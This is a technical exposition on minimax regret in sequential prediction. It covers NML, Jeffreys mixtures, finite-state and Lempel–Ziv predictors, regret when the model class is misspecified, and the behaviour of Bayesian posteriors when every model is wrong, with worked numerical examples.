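$S_n$ can also be infinite. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) notes that the worst-case regret is then infinite too, as it is for a Gaussian whose mean can be any real number. A forecaster can still compete with a weaker comparator. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) replaces the best-fitting model with the model that a chosen estimator selects, and normalizes the likelihoods this gives. If their sum is finite, the regret relative to the estimator's choice is again the same on every sequence.

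Feder and Polyanskiy point out that, for continuous outcomes, $\Gamma_n$ depends on the formula chosen for each density as well as on the distributions. Take the uniform distributions on intervals $[\theta, \theta+1]$. Raising each density from 1 to a million at the left endpoint of its interval changes no probability, because a single point has probability zero. But every outcome $y$ is the left endpoint for the model $\theta=y$, so the best fit in hindsight now has density a million almost everywhere, and $\Gamma_n$ rises sharply while the realizable regret stays the same.

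### How the worst case grows

For $n$ coin tosses we can group the sequences by their number of heads:

$$S_n=\sum_{k=0}^n\binom nk\Big(\frac kn\Big)^k\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that a coin of bias $p=k/n$ produces exactly its expected number of heads, which is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi np(1-p)}$. Replacing the sum by an integral over $p$ gives

$$S_n\approx\sqrt{\frac n{2\pi}}\int_0^1\frac{dp}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\pi\sqrt{\frac n{2\pi}}.$$

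At $n=1000$ this is 39.6, against 40.3 for the exact sum. Either way, $\Gamma_n$ is about 5.3 bits.

The integrand is the square root of the Fisher information, and the same pattern holds for smooth families with $d$ parameters:

$$\Gamma_n=\frac d2\log\frac n{2\pi}+\log\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta+o(1).$$

*Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction* (Xie and Barron, 2000) derives the smallest worst-case regret achievable on long sequences from a finite alphabet, relative to the best model that treats letters as independent draws from one distribution. The sequence itself can be arbitrary. For a four-letter alphabet such as that of DNA, which has three free probabilities, the regret is about 14 bits for a thousand letters.

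Xie and Barron use Bayesian mixtures rather than NML. Mixtures can work because, by the Laplace approximation from the previous section, a mixture under the Jeffreys prior has the same regret wherever the best fit lies. A strategy with nearly constant regret must be nearly optimal, just as NML is exactly optimal because its regret is exactly constant. Takeuchi and Barron call it surprising that the worst case over all sequences agrees with an average over random ones. The agreement isn't automatic, because the approximation breaks down on some sequences.

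### Where the Jeffreys mixture falls short

One kind of failure is the boundary effect from the previous section. If all $n$ tosses are heads, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule has a regret of about $\tfrac12\log_2(\pi n)$ bits, half a bit more than the minimax optimum of about $\tfrac12\log_2(\pi n/2)$. This excess doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

Xie and Barron add prior weight near the edges by mixing in, with a small weight $n^{-r}$, a second prior proportional to $(\theta(1-\theta))^{\alpha-1}$ with $\alpha<\tfrac12$. On an all-heads sequence, the second prior's regret grows like $\alpha\log n$, and its small weight adds $r\log n$. If $\alpha+r<\tfrac12$, the total is below the target for long sequences. On all other sequences, mixing in the second prior adds at most $-\log(1-n^{-r})$ to the regret, which vanishes as $n$ grows. When the edge is artificial, as for coins whose bias is restricted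 to between 0.4 and 0.6, half of a Gaussian peak centred there is cut off. Takeuchi and Barron divide the Jeffreys prior by roughly the fraction of the peak that remains inside, which doubles the prior at the edge.

The other failure can occur anywhere in the parameter space. The width of the likelihood's peak depends on its curvature on the data at hand, called the *empirical Fisher information* $\hat I$. The Jeffreys prior uses the expected value $I$. Keeping track of both, Takeuchi and Barron find that the regret of the Jeffreys mixture is approximately

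$$\frac d2\log\frac n{2\pi}+\log\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta+\frac12\log\frac{\det\hat I(\hat\theta)}{\det I(\hat\theta)}.$$

If the data come from a model in the class, $\hat I$ approaches $I$ by the law of large numbers and the last term disappears. It also disappears on every sequence for *exponential families*, which are models with densities of the form $\exp(\theta\cdot T(x)-\psi(\theta))$ times a factor that doesn't depend on $\theta$, such as coins, Gaussians and Poisson distributions. The data enter the exponent only through a term linear in $\theta$, so they don't affect its curvature in $\theta$. Outside exponential families, some sequences have $\hat I$ well above $I$.

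For example, suppose someone tosses a coin whose unknown bias is the only parameter, records each result with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves a blank. Blanks carry no information about the bias, so $I$ is half of what it is for a fully recorded coin. But an arbitrary sequence may contain no blanks. Then $\hat I=2I$, and the Jeffreys mixture has half a bit too much regret. Changing the prior doesn't help, because the excess is the same at every bias and a prior cannot be raised at every bias at once. Takeuchi and Barron state the general result that, outside exponential families, no mixture confined to the family is asymptotically optimal.

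One solution is to enlarge the family by *exponential tilting*, which multiplies each model's probabilities by $e^{n\beta\cdot(\hat I(\theta)-I(\theta))}$ and rescales them to sum to 1, where $\beta$ is a small new parameter. A positive $\beta$ makes sequences with unusually high curvature more probable. The prior puts nearly all its weight on the original family, where it is close to the Jeffreys prior, and spreads the remaining $n^{-r}$ over the tilted models.

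In the example, tilting changes the rate at which results are recorded. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tosses were recorded. A model with a recording rate of 0.6 then has a log loss about 29 bits lower than any member of the original family, while the small weight and the extra parameter add only roughly ten bits. So on sequences like this the enlarged mixture has a lower loss than the best member of the class, and its regret is negative. When the rate is close enough to 1/2 that tilting gains nothing, $\hat I/I$ is so close to 1 that the original excess is negligible.

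Takeuchi and Barron prove that tilting restores the formula for $\Gamma_n$ in a range of non-exponential families, generally for sequences whose best fit lies away from the edge. For mixtures of fixed components in unknown proportions, they combine tilting with the edge correction to cover all sequences. Markov chains of a fixed order behave like an exponential family in the long run, so they need no tilting.

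### The price of hindsight

For $n=1000$ tosses, $C_n$ is 4.6 bits and $\Gamma_n$ is 5.3 bits. The difference is half a nat, or 0.72 bits, and the two formulas show that with $d$ parameters it is $d/2$ nats. Where the Jeffreys mixture is optimal for both, the forecasts are the same, so the difference comes from the comparator. The best fit in hindsight beats the true model by half a nat per parameter, as mentioned in the previous section.

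Feder and Polyanskiy tested this explanation by keeping the source realizable and changing only the comparator:

$$\bar C_n=\min_Q\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{Y^n\sim P_\theta}\Big[\max_{\theta'}\log\frac{P_{\theta'}(Y^n)}{Q(Y^n)}\Big].$$

If hindsight is the cause, $\bar C_n$ should be as large as $\Gamma_n$. To see that it is, average the expectation over any prior $w$. The data then have the mixture distribution $Q_w$, and since the best likelihood is $S_n$ times the NML probability, the average is

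$$\Gamma_n+D(Q_w\|Q)-D(Q_w\|Q_{\rm NML})\ \ge\ \Gamma_n-D(Q_w\|Q_{\rm NML}).$$

So $\bar C_n$ falls short of $\Gamma_n$ by at most the divergence of the nearest Bayesian mixture from NML. Barron and colleagues had identified the same divergence as the gap between the worst-case and expected versions of regret against the best fit. Feder and Polyanskiy find that this divergence shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ for a Gaussian mean in a bounded interval. It is zero for two coin tosses because NML is itself a mixture. Putting weight 0.3 on the two-headed coin, 0.3 on the two-tailed coin and 0.4 on the fair one reproduces the probabilities in the table. The forecaster's regret against the best coin in hindsight is therefore 1.32 bits whether the opponent can write down any sequence or can only choose a coin and toss it. The regret against the true coin is 1.09 bits.

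They also report that $\Gamma_n$ is the regret when the source may be any *exchangeable* distribution, meaning that all orderings of the same outcomes are equally likely. The regret is thus as large for a well-shuffled sequence as for one in the worst possible order. This makes sense for models that treat the outcomes as independent, since their best fit depends only on the counts.

Barron and colleagues prefer the hindsight comparator because anyone can compute it from the data, whereas the true model is unknown. They call $\log S_n$ the *parametric complexity* of the class. Adding it to the loss of the best fit gives a total code length for the data, and one can choose between classes by comparing these totals. A larger class fits better but has a larger $S_n$.

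### Comparators with memory

These guarantees are only relative to a class that may itself predict poorly, as the fixed coins do on the 1,000 alternating tosses of the first section. A stronger guarantee requires comparators that use the past. The simplest are Markov models, which forecast from the last $m$ outcomes. The forecaster can run a separate Krichevsky–Trofimov rule for each of the $2^m$ possible contexts. With $m=1$ on the alternating tosses, each of the two rules is applied to about 500 identical outcomes and loses 5.3 bits. Adding one bit for the first toss brings the total to under 12 bits.

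A forecaster doesn't need to know the right memory length. By the two-line proof, a mixture that gives memory $m$ the weight $2^{-(m+1)}$ trails the forecaster who knew $m$ by at most $m+1$ bits. The number of contexts can add much more regret. Over a million tosses, memory 10 gives 1,024 contexts with about a thousand tosses each, and the regret is up to about 6,000 bits, or 0.006 bits per toss. Memory 20 gives about a million contexts with about one toss each, so the regret can be about one bit per toss, which makes the guarantee worthless.

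*Optimal Sequential Probability Assignment for Individual Sequences* (Weinberger, Merhav and Feder, 1994) proves a lower bound on this excess loss that holds for most sequences. The bound is about $\tfrac12\log n$ per parameter, the same form as the classical bound for random sources. It covers a wider class of comparators, the *finite-state* predictors. A finite-state predictor has a fixed number of internal states. Each outcome moves it to a new state according to a fixed table, and its forecast depends only on its current state. A Markov model with memory $m$ is a finite-state predictor with $2^m$ states. Another finite-state predictor might track whether the number of heads so far is odd or even, which cannot be determined from any fixed number of recent tosses.

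Merhav and Feder (1993), in *Universal Schemes for Sequential Decision from Individual Data Sequences*, show that Markov machines with sufficiently long memory do almost as well as any given finite-state machine. For log-loss, this is because someone who knows the last $m$ outcomes lacks only the state the machine was in before them. If the machine has $s$ states, knowing that state would save at most $\log_2 s$ bits in total over $m+1$ successive predictions. On a long sequence, the best Markov model with memory $m$ therefore loses at most $\log_2(s)/(m+1)$ bits per outcome more than the machine. For a two-state machine and a memory of nine outcomes, this bound is 0.1 bits per outcome.

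Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, gave the idea its general form, counting wrong guesses instead of measuring log-loss. They define the *finite-state predictability* of an infinite binary sequence as the smallest fraction of errors that any finite-state predictor can achieve on it. The sequence has to be infinite because a machine with $n$ states can predict any sequence of $n$ outcomes without error by storing it. They prove that a single predictor with no knowledge of the sequence attains this fraction in the long run. It has to randomize its guesses, since for any deterministic rule there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong.

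One such predictor comes from the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which cuts a sequence into the shortest phrases that haven't occurred before. The alternating tosses become H, T, HT, HTH, TH, THT, HTHT and so on. The phrases form a tree, where each new phrase extends an earlier one by one outcome. At each branching point, the predictor counts how often each outcome has followed and guesses from those counts. As the phrases lengthen, it uses longer contexts, so it eventually predicts as well as any machine with a fixed number of states.

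Convergence can be slow. As a compressor, Lempel–Ziv describes each phrase by a pointer to an earlier phrase plus one new outcome. A thousand alternating tosses form 63 phrases of seven bits each, or 441 bits in total, against 12 for the forecaster who looked back one toss. A million tosses take about 24,000 bits. The number of bits per toss goes to zero, as the theorem guarantees, but the theorem cannot give a rate that holds against all machines at once, because at any length $n$ some machine with $n$ states predicts every toss correctly.

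These universal predictors also need memory that grows with the data, if only to store their counts. Meron and Feder's *Optimal finite state universal coding of individual sequences* studies universal predictors limited to $K$ states. Without randomization, such a predictor can output at most $K$ different probabilities. If a coin's bias falls between two of them, the predictor's regret against the best fixed coin grows in proportion to $n$.

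## How much more does it cost when the model class is wrong?

When the source may lie outside the model class, the smallest worst-case regret $F_n$ is at least $C_n$ and at most $\Gamma_n$. For a smooth class with $d$ parameters, these bounds are only $d/2$ nats apart, so misspecification can't add much. For richer classes, the bounds can be far apart, or $\Gamma_n$ can be infinite, and they give little information about $F_n$.

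Takeuchi and Barron raised the question in a 1998 conference paper, *Robustly Minimax Codes for Universal Data Compression*. According to Feder and Polyanskiy, its methods apply only to classes with finitely many parameters and to restricted data classes, which leave out the case where the source may be any i.i.d. distribution. They add that the paper only sketches its proofs and that the versions in circulation state different conditions on the data class. According to Vituri and Feder, hardly anyone pursued the problem until 2021. That year, Feder and Polyanskiy studied long sequences, and Painsky and Feder's *Robust Universal Inference* concentrated on small samples.

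### A penalty for distance from the class

Write $D(P\|\Theta)=\min_\theta D(P\|P_\theta)$ for the divergence of a source from its KL projection, taken over the whole sequence. The misspecified regret from the first section is then

$$F_n=\min_Q\max_{P\in\Phi}\big[D(P\|Q)-D(P\|\Theta)\big].$$

As in the redundancy-capacity theorem, we can let the opponent draw the source from a prior $\pi$, now on $\Phi$, and exchange the minimum and the maximum. Under mild conditions a minimax theorem allows this, because the average of the bracket is convex in $Q$ and linear in $\pi$. The penalty $D(P\|\Theta)$ doesn't depend on $Q$, so the forecaster's best reply is again the mixture $Q_\pi$, and the average of $D(P\|Q_\pi)$ is the mutual information between the source and the data. Hence

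$$F_n=\max_\pi\Big\{I_\pi(P;Y^n)-\mathbb E_\pi\big[D(P\|\Theta)\big]\Big\}.$$

Both 2021 papers give this formula. When $\Phi=\Theta$ the penalty is zero, and the formula reduces to the redundancy-capacity theorem.

Suppose the class contains the coins with bias between 0.4 and 0.6, and the source can be any coin. For one toss, the worst prior puts half its weight on a two-headed coin and half on a two-tailed one. The toss reveals which coin was used, so the mutual information between the coin and the toss is one bit. Each of these coins has a divergence of $\log_2(1/0.6)=0.74$ bits from the class, and subtracting this from the mutual information gives $F_1=0.26$ bits. This equals $\Gamma_1$ and is about nine times $C_1$, which is 0.03 bits.

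With two tosses the same prior is useless to the opponent, because the information is still one bit but the penalty has doubled to 1.47 bits. At a thousand tosses the penalty is 737 bits. For i.i.d. sources the penalty is always proportional to $n$, whereas the information about a smooth data class grows only like $\log n$, so the worst prior has to move towards the model class as the sequence gets longer.

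$F_n$ is never negative, so under the worst prior the average penalty is no larger than the information, which is at most $C_n(\Phi)$, the realizable regret of the whole data class. For all coins and a thousand tosses, $C_n(\Phi)$ is about 4.6 bits. A coin of bias 0.8 has a penalty of 132 bits. The worst prior can therefore put at most 4.6/132, or 3.5 percent, of its weight on coins with a penalty at least that large.

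In extreme cases, the prior can't put any weight outside the model class. Vituri and Feder (2024), in *Universal Batch Learning Under The Misspecification Setting*, consider models that use only some letters of an alphabet, while the source may use all of them. A source that produces any of the other letters has infinite divergence from every model, so putting prior weight on it makes the penalty infinite. The misspecified regret therefore equals the realizable regret.

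More often the worst prior extends slightly past the edge of the class. Painsky and Feder computed it for Gaussian models with unit variance and a mean between $-1.5$ and $1.5$, when the source may be a unit-variance Gaussian with any mean. It puts weight on means outside the interval because a mean a small distance $\delta$ outside has a penalty of only $\delta^2/2$ per outcome, while the gain in information from spreading the means is proportional to $\delta$.

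The maximizing prior rarely has a formula, but Painsky and Feder give an algorithm for computing it. It starts from any prior on the sources and finds the regret of the resulting mixture under each source. It then multiplies each source's weight by $e$ to the power of that regret, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and repeats. Sources with high regret gain weight until all the sources that still have weight have the same regret.

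The result can also be read as a kind of triangle inequality. KL divergence doesn't obey the usual triangle inequality, but the optimal predictor satisfies $D(P\|Q)\le D(P\|\Theta)+F_n$ for every source in the data class. If the true coin has bias 0.8, for example, the forecaster's extra loss over a thousand tosses is at most 132 bits for the class's distance from the truth, plus less than 3 bits for not knowing which model is best.

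Feder and Polyanskiy prove that exactly one strategy attains $F_n$ if $F_n$ is finite and every source in $\Phi$ has finite divergence from the class. For Gaussian models, the divergence condition excludes every source with infinite variance. It also excludes every source that gives some single value positive probability, because a Gaussian gives every single value probability zero.

### A thin shell around the class

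If the worst prior stays near the class, it should be enough to protect against sources near the class. Feder and Polyanskiy make this precise. Let $\Theta_\varepsilon$ be the set of sources in $\Phi$ whose divergence from the class is at most $\varepsilon$ per outcome, a thin shell around $\Theta$ together with $\Theta$ itself. If $C_n(\Phi)/n$ tends to zero and $\varepsilon$ shrinks more slowly than that ratio, then

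$$C_n(\Theta)\ \le\ F_n\ \le\ C_n(\Theta_\varepsilon)+o(1).$$

Their proof uses the averaging argument from the coin example to show that little prior weight can lie outside the shell. Vituri and Feder use the same proof for learning from a batch of data.

There is also a direct way to see it, by building a strategy. The forecaster gives weight $1-\lambda$ to the best strategy for sources in the shell, and a small weight $\lambda$ to the best strategy for all of $\Phi$. If the source is in the shell, the mixing adds at most $-\log(1-\lambda)$ to the regret. If the source is outside, the part with weight $\lambda$ ensures that $D(P\|Q)\le C_n(\Phi)+\log(1/\lambda)$. Subtracting a penalty of more than $n\varepsilon$ leaves a regret below

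$$C_n(\Phi)+\log\frac1\lambda-n\varepsilon,$$

which is negative once $n\varepsilon$ is large enough.

For a million tosses and coins with bias between 0.4 and 0.6, $C_n(\Theta)$ is about 6.6 bits and $C_n(\Phi)$ is 9.6 bits. With $\lambda=1/1000$, $\log_2(1/\lambda)$ is about 10 bits. If the shell contains every coin with a total penalty of up to 13 bits, the regret outside it is below $9.6+10-13=6.6$ bits, so only the shell matters. This shell covers biases from about 0.398 to 0.602, and its realizable regret is 0.03 bits more than that of the class. $F_n$ is therefore within about 0.03 bits of $C_n$, while $\Gamma_n$ is 0.72 bits above $C_n$.

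The bound is useful only if thickening the class a little doesn't make it much richer. Feder and Polyanskiy give an example where it does. Each outcome is an infinite list of Gaussian numbers, each with unit variance and its own mean. In the model class, the first mean lies between 0 and 1 and all the others are 0. In the data class, the first mean lies between 0 and 1, the second between 0 and 1/2, the third between 0 and 1/4, and so on.

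The class has one free parameter, so $C_n(\Theta)$ grows like $\tfrac12\log n$. A shell of any fixed thickness contains sources in which all the later means vary a little. About $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ of these means can be detected from $n$ outcomes, and each adds at most about $\tfrac12\log n$ to the regret, so $C_n(\Theta_\varepsilon)$ grows like $\log^2 n$. At a million outcomes, $C_n(\Theta)$ is 5.5 nats. The sum of the individual-sequence regrets for the separate means is about 31 nats, which is an upper bound for the whole data class.

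In this example $F_n$ stays small even though the upper bound is loose. All the models make the same forecasts for every number after the first in each list, so a forecaster who copies them has the same loss on those numbers as the comparator. Only the first number contributes to the regret, and its source is in the class, so $F_n=C_n(\Theta)$. Even $\Gamma_n$ grows only like $\tfrac12\log n$ here. The upper bound is loose because it is computed as if every source in the shell were a model, which ignores the penalty. Even a small divergence of $\varepsilon$ per outcome adds up to $n\varepsilon$ over the sequence.

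### Gaussian models and arbitrary i.i.d. data

When outcomes are real numbers, the shell theorem doesn't cover the set of all i.i.d. sources, the data class that matters most in learning theory. A single outcome can be enough to identify which of infinitely many sources produced it, so $C_n(\Phi)$ is infinite even for $n=1$.

Feder and Polyanskiy treat this case separately for Gaussian models. The models have unit variance in each of $d$ dimensions, and their mean lies in a closed, bounded set of positive volume. The source can be any i.i.d. distribution at all, including discrete ones, lopsided ones and ones with infinite variance. They prove that

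$$F_n=C_n+o(1),\qquad \Gamma_n=C_n+\frac d2+o(1).$$

In one dimension, with means between $-1$ and $1$ and a thousand outcomes, the asymptotic formulas give about 2.73 nats for $C_n$ and 3.23 nats for $\Gamma_n$, whose exact value is 3.27. So in the long run, a forecaster who knows only that the data are i.i.d. has no more regret than one who knows they are Gaussian with unit variance.

Neither of the standard predictors achieves this. Take NML first. On every sequence it trails the best fit in hindsight by exactly $\Gamma_n$. The comparator is the KL projection, which for a source with mean $\mu$ inside the allowed range is the Gaussian with the same mean. The projection also trails the best fit, by $\tfrac n2(\bar y-\mu)^2$, where $\bar y$ is the sample mean. This averages $V/2$ for a source with variance $V$, as long as $\bar y$ stays within the range. NML's regret is therefore

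$$\Gamma_n-\frac V2.$$

If $V=1$, as for the models, this is $C_n$. But a source that produces the same number every time has $V=0$, so the best fit is no better than the projection, and NML has regret $\Gamma_n$. The Jeffreys mixture, which for this class weights all means equally, has the same problem.

Feder and Polyanskiy's first correction is to run NML with Gaussians whose variance is slightly below 1, namely $1-1/n$, or 0.999 for a thousand outcomes. A narrower Gaussian has a higher peak, which lowers the total loss by half a nat over the whole sequence. It also penalizes spread more heavily, which raises the loss by $V/2$ on average. The regret becomes

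$$\Gamma_n-\frac12+\frac V2-\frac V2=\Gamma_n-\frac12,$$

which is $C_n$ whatever the variance of the source. This is enough for sources whose tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian.

### Rare outliers

Heavier tails cause a different problem. In Feder and Polyanskiy's example, the means lie between $-1$ and $1$ and $n=1000$. The source almost always produces 0, but with probability one in four million it produces either $2000$ or $-2000$, with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and its variance is exactly 1.

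In 3,999 out of 4,000 runs of a thousand outcomes, every outcome is 0. The projection, the Gaussian with mean 0, is then also the best fit, so choosing the model in hindsight gains nothing. In the remaining run, a single outlier moves the sample mean to $2$ or $-2$. The class only contains means from $-1$ to $1$, so its best model beats the projection by 1,500 nats, and the average gain from hindsight over all runs is 3/8 of a nat. A model with the same mean as the sample would beat the projection by 2,000 nats, which would make the average gain the usual half a nat. NML's regret is therefore $C_n+\tfrac18$.

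The excess doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, because the opponent can choose larger and rarer outliers for longer sequences. Even larger outliers bring the excess close to half a nat, so NML's worst case over i.i.d. sources is essentially $\Gamma_n$. The lowered variance doesn't help, because it saves half a nat on each ordinary run but loses 2,000 nats on the run with the outlier, and these cancel on average. The Jeffreys mixture also fails, since it gives no weight to means outside the range.

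The solution is to mix in another density with a small weight $\lambda$. Given the sample mean, this density has the same conditional distribution of outcomes as the models. It gives the sample mean a two-sided exponential distribution, whose density falls off like $e^{-\alpha|\bar y|}$, much more slowly than a Gaussian's. On the run with the outlier, NML loses 500 nats because the sample mean is outside the range. With $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the exponential component reduces this loss to about 7 nats, of which 4.6 come from its small weight. Averaged over 4,000 runs, the excess of 1/8 almost disappears. On ordinary runs the extra component adds about 0.01 nats.

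The exponential component also handles the remaining sources. If the source's mean is well outside the range, the projection incurs a fixed extra loss per outcome that the forecaster can avoid, so the regret is negative for long sequences. If the source has infinite variance, the projection's loss grows with the square of the sample mean, while the exponential component's loss grows only in proportion to it, so the expected regret is minus infinity. Outliers can therefore cause the forecaster large regret only when they are too rare to add much to the projection's average loss.

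### One predictor for all three settings

Since the models are i.i.d. sources, this predictor's regret is also at most $C_n+o(1)$ in the realizable setting. Feder and Polyanskiy state that its regret also comes within $o(1)$ of $\Gamma_n$ on every individual sequence, but their short argument, which compares the predictor with NML, overlooks the lowered variance. On a sequence whose sample mean is inside the range and whose sample variance is 3, the narrower Gaussians penalize the spread, and their regret is about $\Gamma_n+1$. For sequences with more spread, the exponential component limits the excess, but only to a constant that depends on its weight.

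The forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping NML with variance 1 as the main component and giving a small weight to versions with variances between 1/2 and 1, in addition to the exponential component. On any sequence, the regret then exceeds $\Gamma_n$ by at most $-\log$ of the main component's weight, and this excess is close to zero. If the source's variance is well below 1, the narrower versions will often beat the main component by far more than the penalty for their small weight. So the regret on i.i.d. sources stays near $C_n$ or below it.

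The extra components serve the same purpose as the tilted distributions that Takeuchi and Barron add for non-exponential families. Both increase the loss very slightly on ordinary data and protect against data that the models handle badly.

A forecaster who always predicts with a single model from the class can't get this protection. If the forecaster uses the Gaussian centred on the average of the $t$ outcomes so far, and the source has variance $V$, that average has variance $V/t$. This adds $V/(2t)$ nats to the expected loss on the next outcome, so the regret grows like $\tfrac V2\log n$. Over a thousand outcomes, this leading term is 13.8 nats for a source with variance 4, compared with 3.5 nats for variance 1. In the general result for one-parameter exponential families, which Feder and Polyanskiy credit to Grünwald and De Rooij, the ratio of the source's variance to the projection's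 variance replaces $V$. Grünwald and Kotłowski later showed that no other rule for picking a single model improves the rate.

Averaging over the models avoids this. Away from the edges of the range, the averaged forecast is a Gaussian with variance $1+1/t$ instead of 1. The expected squared error is larger by the same factor, so $V$ cancels from the extra loss, which is $\tfrac12\log(1+1/t)$ per outcome and adds up to $\tfrac12\log n$.

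Feder and Polyanskiy suggest choosing between model classes by designing one predictor per class against all i.i.d. sources, running each on the data, and picking the class whose predictor has the lowest loss. The minimum description length principle, the comparison of total code lengths described earlier, usually relies on predictors designed for the realizable or the individual-sequence setting. Feder and Polyanskiy expect their method to be much less sensitive to outliers, but their paper doesn't test this on data.

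### Larger classes and open questions

For some classes, misspecification can make the regret infinite. Feder and Polyanskiy consider the class of all distributions on $0,1,2,\dots$ with mean at most 1. Its realizable regret grows roughly like $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, so the regret per outcome tends to zero. But $\Gamma_n$ is infinite, even for a single outcome. For any $k\ge1$, a model in the class can give $k$ probability $1/k$ and put the rest on 0, so the sum of the best likelihoods includes $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, which diverges. They report that $F_n$ over all i.i.d. sources is also infinite, even if the source must have finite divergence from the class, so a forecaster who wrongly assumes that the truth is in the class has no worst-case guarantee.

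Weinberger and Feder (2022), in *On Information-Theoretic Determination of Misspecified Rates of Convergence*, look for general bounds in terms of the size of the model class. For a misspecified source $P$ whose projection is $P_{\theta^*}$, Yang and Barron's covering argument with a list of $N$ models gives

$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \log N+n\,\mathbb E_P\Big[\log\frac{P_{\theta^*}(Y)}{P_{\bar\theta}(Y)}\Big]$$

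for any model $P_{\bar\theta}$ on the list. The last term is now an average under $P$, which can make two similar models look very different. For example, the unit-variance Gaussians with means 1 and 0.9 have a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats. If the source has mean 10, the model with mean 0.9 loses 0.9 nats more per outcome than the one with mean 1.

An ordinary covering of the class is therefore not enough. Weinberger and Feder derive upper and lower bounds on the misspecified regret from "projected" versions of the covering count and the packing count (the number of well-separated models that fit in the class). They relate these counts to the geometry of the KL projection, which they call the M-projection.

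Feder and Polyanskiy end their paper with six problems and mark the one on the whole-number class as closed. They also ask whether $F_n$ can grow much faster than $C_n$ when $\Gamma_n$ is finite. For Gaussian models, they ask how quickly $F_n-C_n$ vanishes and whether any Bayesian mixture can attain $F_n$ up to $o(1)$. The remaining problems are to extend the uniqueness theorem to all i.i.d. sources, and the Gaussian theorem to exponential families and to smooth families in general.

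Vituri and Feder wrote in 2026 that the known results give a "fairly complete picture" of sequential prediction when the outcomes have no accompanying inputs. They summarize the mutual-information formula with its algorithm, the shell theorem and the two Gaussian examples, all in their 2021 form.

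## Do Bayesian mixtures still work when every model is wrong?

The predictor that attains $F_n$ is a mixture over the data class, and few forecasters could write it down. Most instead average the models they have, with weights from Bayes' rule, knowing that none is exactly right. This usually adds little to the total log-loss, but it can fail badly for other aims, such as predictions with a small squared error.

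The weights after $n$ outcomes form the *posterior distribution*. If the outcomes are independent draws from a source $P$, the log odds between two models grow in proportion to $n$, at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences from $P$. Suppose the true coin has bias 0.8 and the models are coins with bias 0.5 and 0.6. The log odds in favour of the 0.6 coin grow by 0.146 bits per toss on average, so after 100 tosses the odds are about 25,000 to 1.

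With a continuous class, the posterior concentrates around the KL projection $\theta^*$. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, credits this result to Berk in 1966 and to later work by Kleijn and van der Vaart and by Walker. The theorems need regularity conditions, which Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe as much stronger than those for a correct model. Concentration at a single point also requires the projection to be unique. If the true coin is fair and the models have bias 0.2 and 0.8, both are equally far from the truth. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, and each unit of difference adds two bits to the log-likelihood gap between the models. The posterior then favors one of the two models, determined by chance, at odds of about a million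 to one.

### The posterior has the wrong width

Even when the posterior settles in the right place, its spread can be misleading. Two matrices, both evaluated at $\theta^*$, describe the problem:

$$J=\mathbb E_P\big[-\nabla^2\log P_{\theta^*}(Y)\big],\qquad K=\mathbb E_P\big[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(Y)\,\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(Y)^{\top}\big].$$

$J$ is the expected curvature of the log-loss and $K$ is the variance of its gradient. If $P$ belongs to the class, both equal the Fisher information $I(\theta^*)$. Otherwise they can differ from it and from each other.

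After $n$ outcomes the log-likelihood has curvature of about $nJ$, so the posterior is approximately Gaussian with covariance $J^{-1}/n$. The best-fitting parameter $\hat\theta$ varies from sample to sample by a different amount. It is the point where the gradients add up to zero, and a linear approximation gives $\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx J^{-1}\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient at $\theta^*$. Since $\bar g$ has covariance $K/n$, the covariance of $\hat\theta$ is

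$$\frac1n\,J^{-1}KJ^{-1},$$

which statisticians call the *sandwich* covariance. Jewson cites Huber's 1967 work for it.

For Gaussian models with unit variance, $J=1$ and $K$ is the variance $V$ of the source. If $V=4$, the posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, while the sample mean has one of $2/\sqrt n$. A 95 percent posterior interval then contains the true mean in only about 67 percent of samples. More data doesn't improve this coverage, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

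### What a mixture over the models costs

Vituri and Feder ask how much regret a forecaster must accept when the predictor has to be a mixture of models in $\Theta$, while the source can be anything in $\Phi$. For smooth classes with $d$ parameters and i.i.d. sources, their answer in nats is

$$\frac d2\log\frac n{2\pi}+\log\int\sqrt{|I(\theta)|}\,d\theta+\frac12\max_{P\in\Phi}\Big(\log\frac{|J|}{|I(\theta^*)|}-\operatorname{trace}(KJ^{-1})\Big)+o(1),$$

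where the bars denote determinants. The Jeffreys mixture attains this value.

The formula comes from comparing the losses of the mixture and the projection with the loss of the best fit in hindsight. By Laplace's approximation, the Jeffreys mixture's loss exceeds the best fit's by the first two terms plus $\frac12\log(|\hat I|/|I|)$, where $\hat I$ is the empirical Fisher information, which approaches $J$ for i.i.d. data. The projection's loss exceeds the best fit's by $\frac n2(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}J(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$, which averages $\frac12\operatorname{trace}(KJ^{-1})$ because $\hat\theta$ has the sandwich covariance. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the mixture's regret against the projection.

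If the model is correct, $J=K=I$, the logarithm is zero and the trace is $d$, so the formula gives $C_n$. If $K=0$ and $J=I$, the best fit has no advantage over the projection and the formula gives $\Gamma_n$. For exponential families $J$ always equals $I$, so the regret lies between these two values whenever the data class includes the models. For other families it can fall outside this range. In the earlier example of a coin whose results go unrecorded half the time, a source that records every toss has $J=K=2I$. The trace is still 1, but the logarithm raises the Jeffreys mixture's regret to half a bit above $C_n$.

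For one-dimensional Gaussian models with unit variance, the formula gives $\Gamma_n-\frac12\min V$, where the minimum is over the variances of the allowed sources. The regret therefore rises to $\Gamma_n$ when the data class has sources of every variance. The unconfined predictor of the previous section, which includes components from outside the class, still has regret $C_n$.

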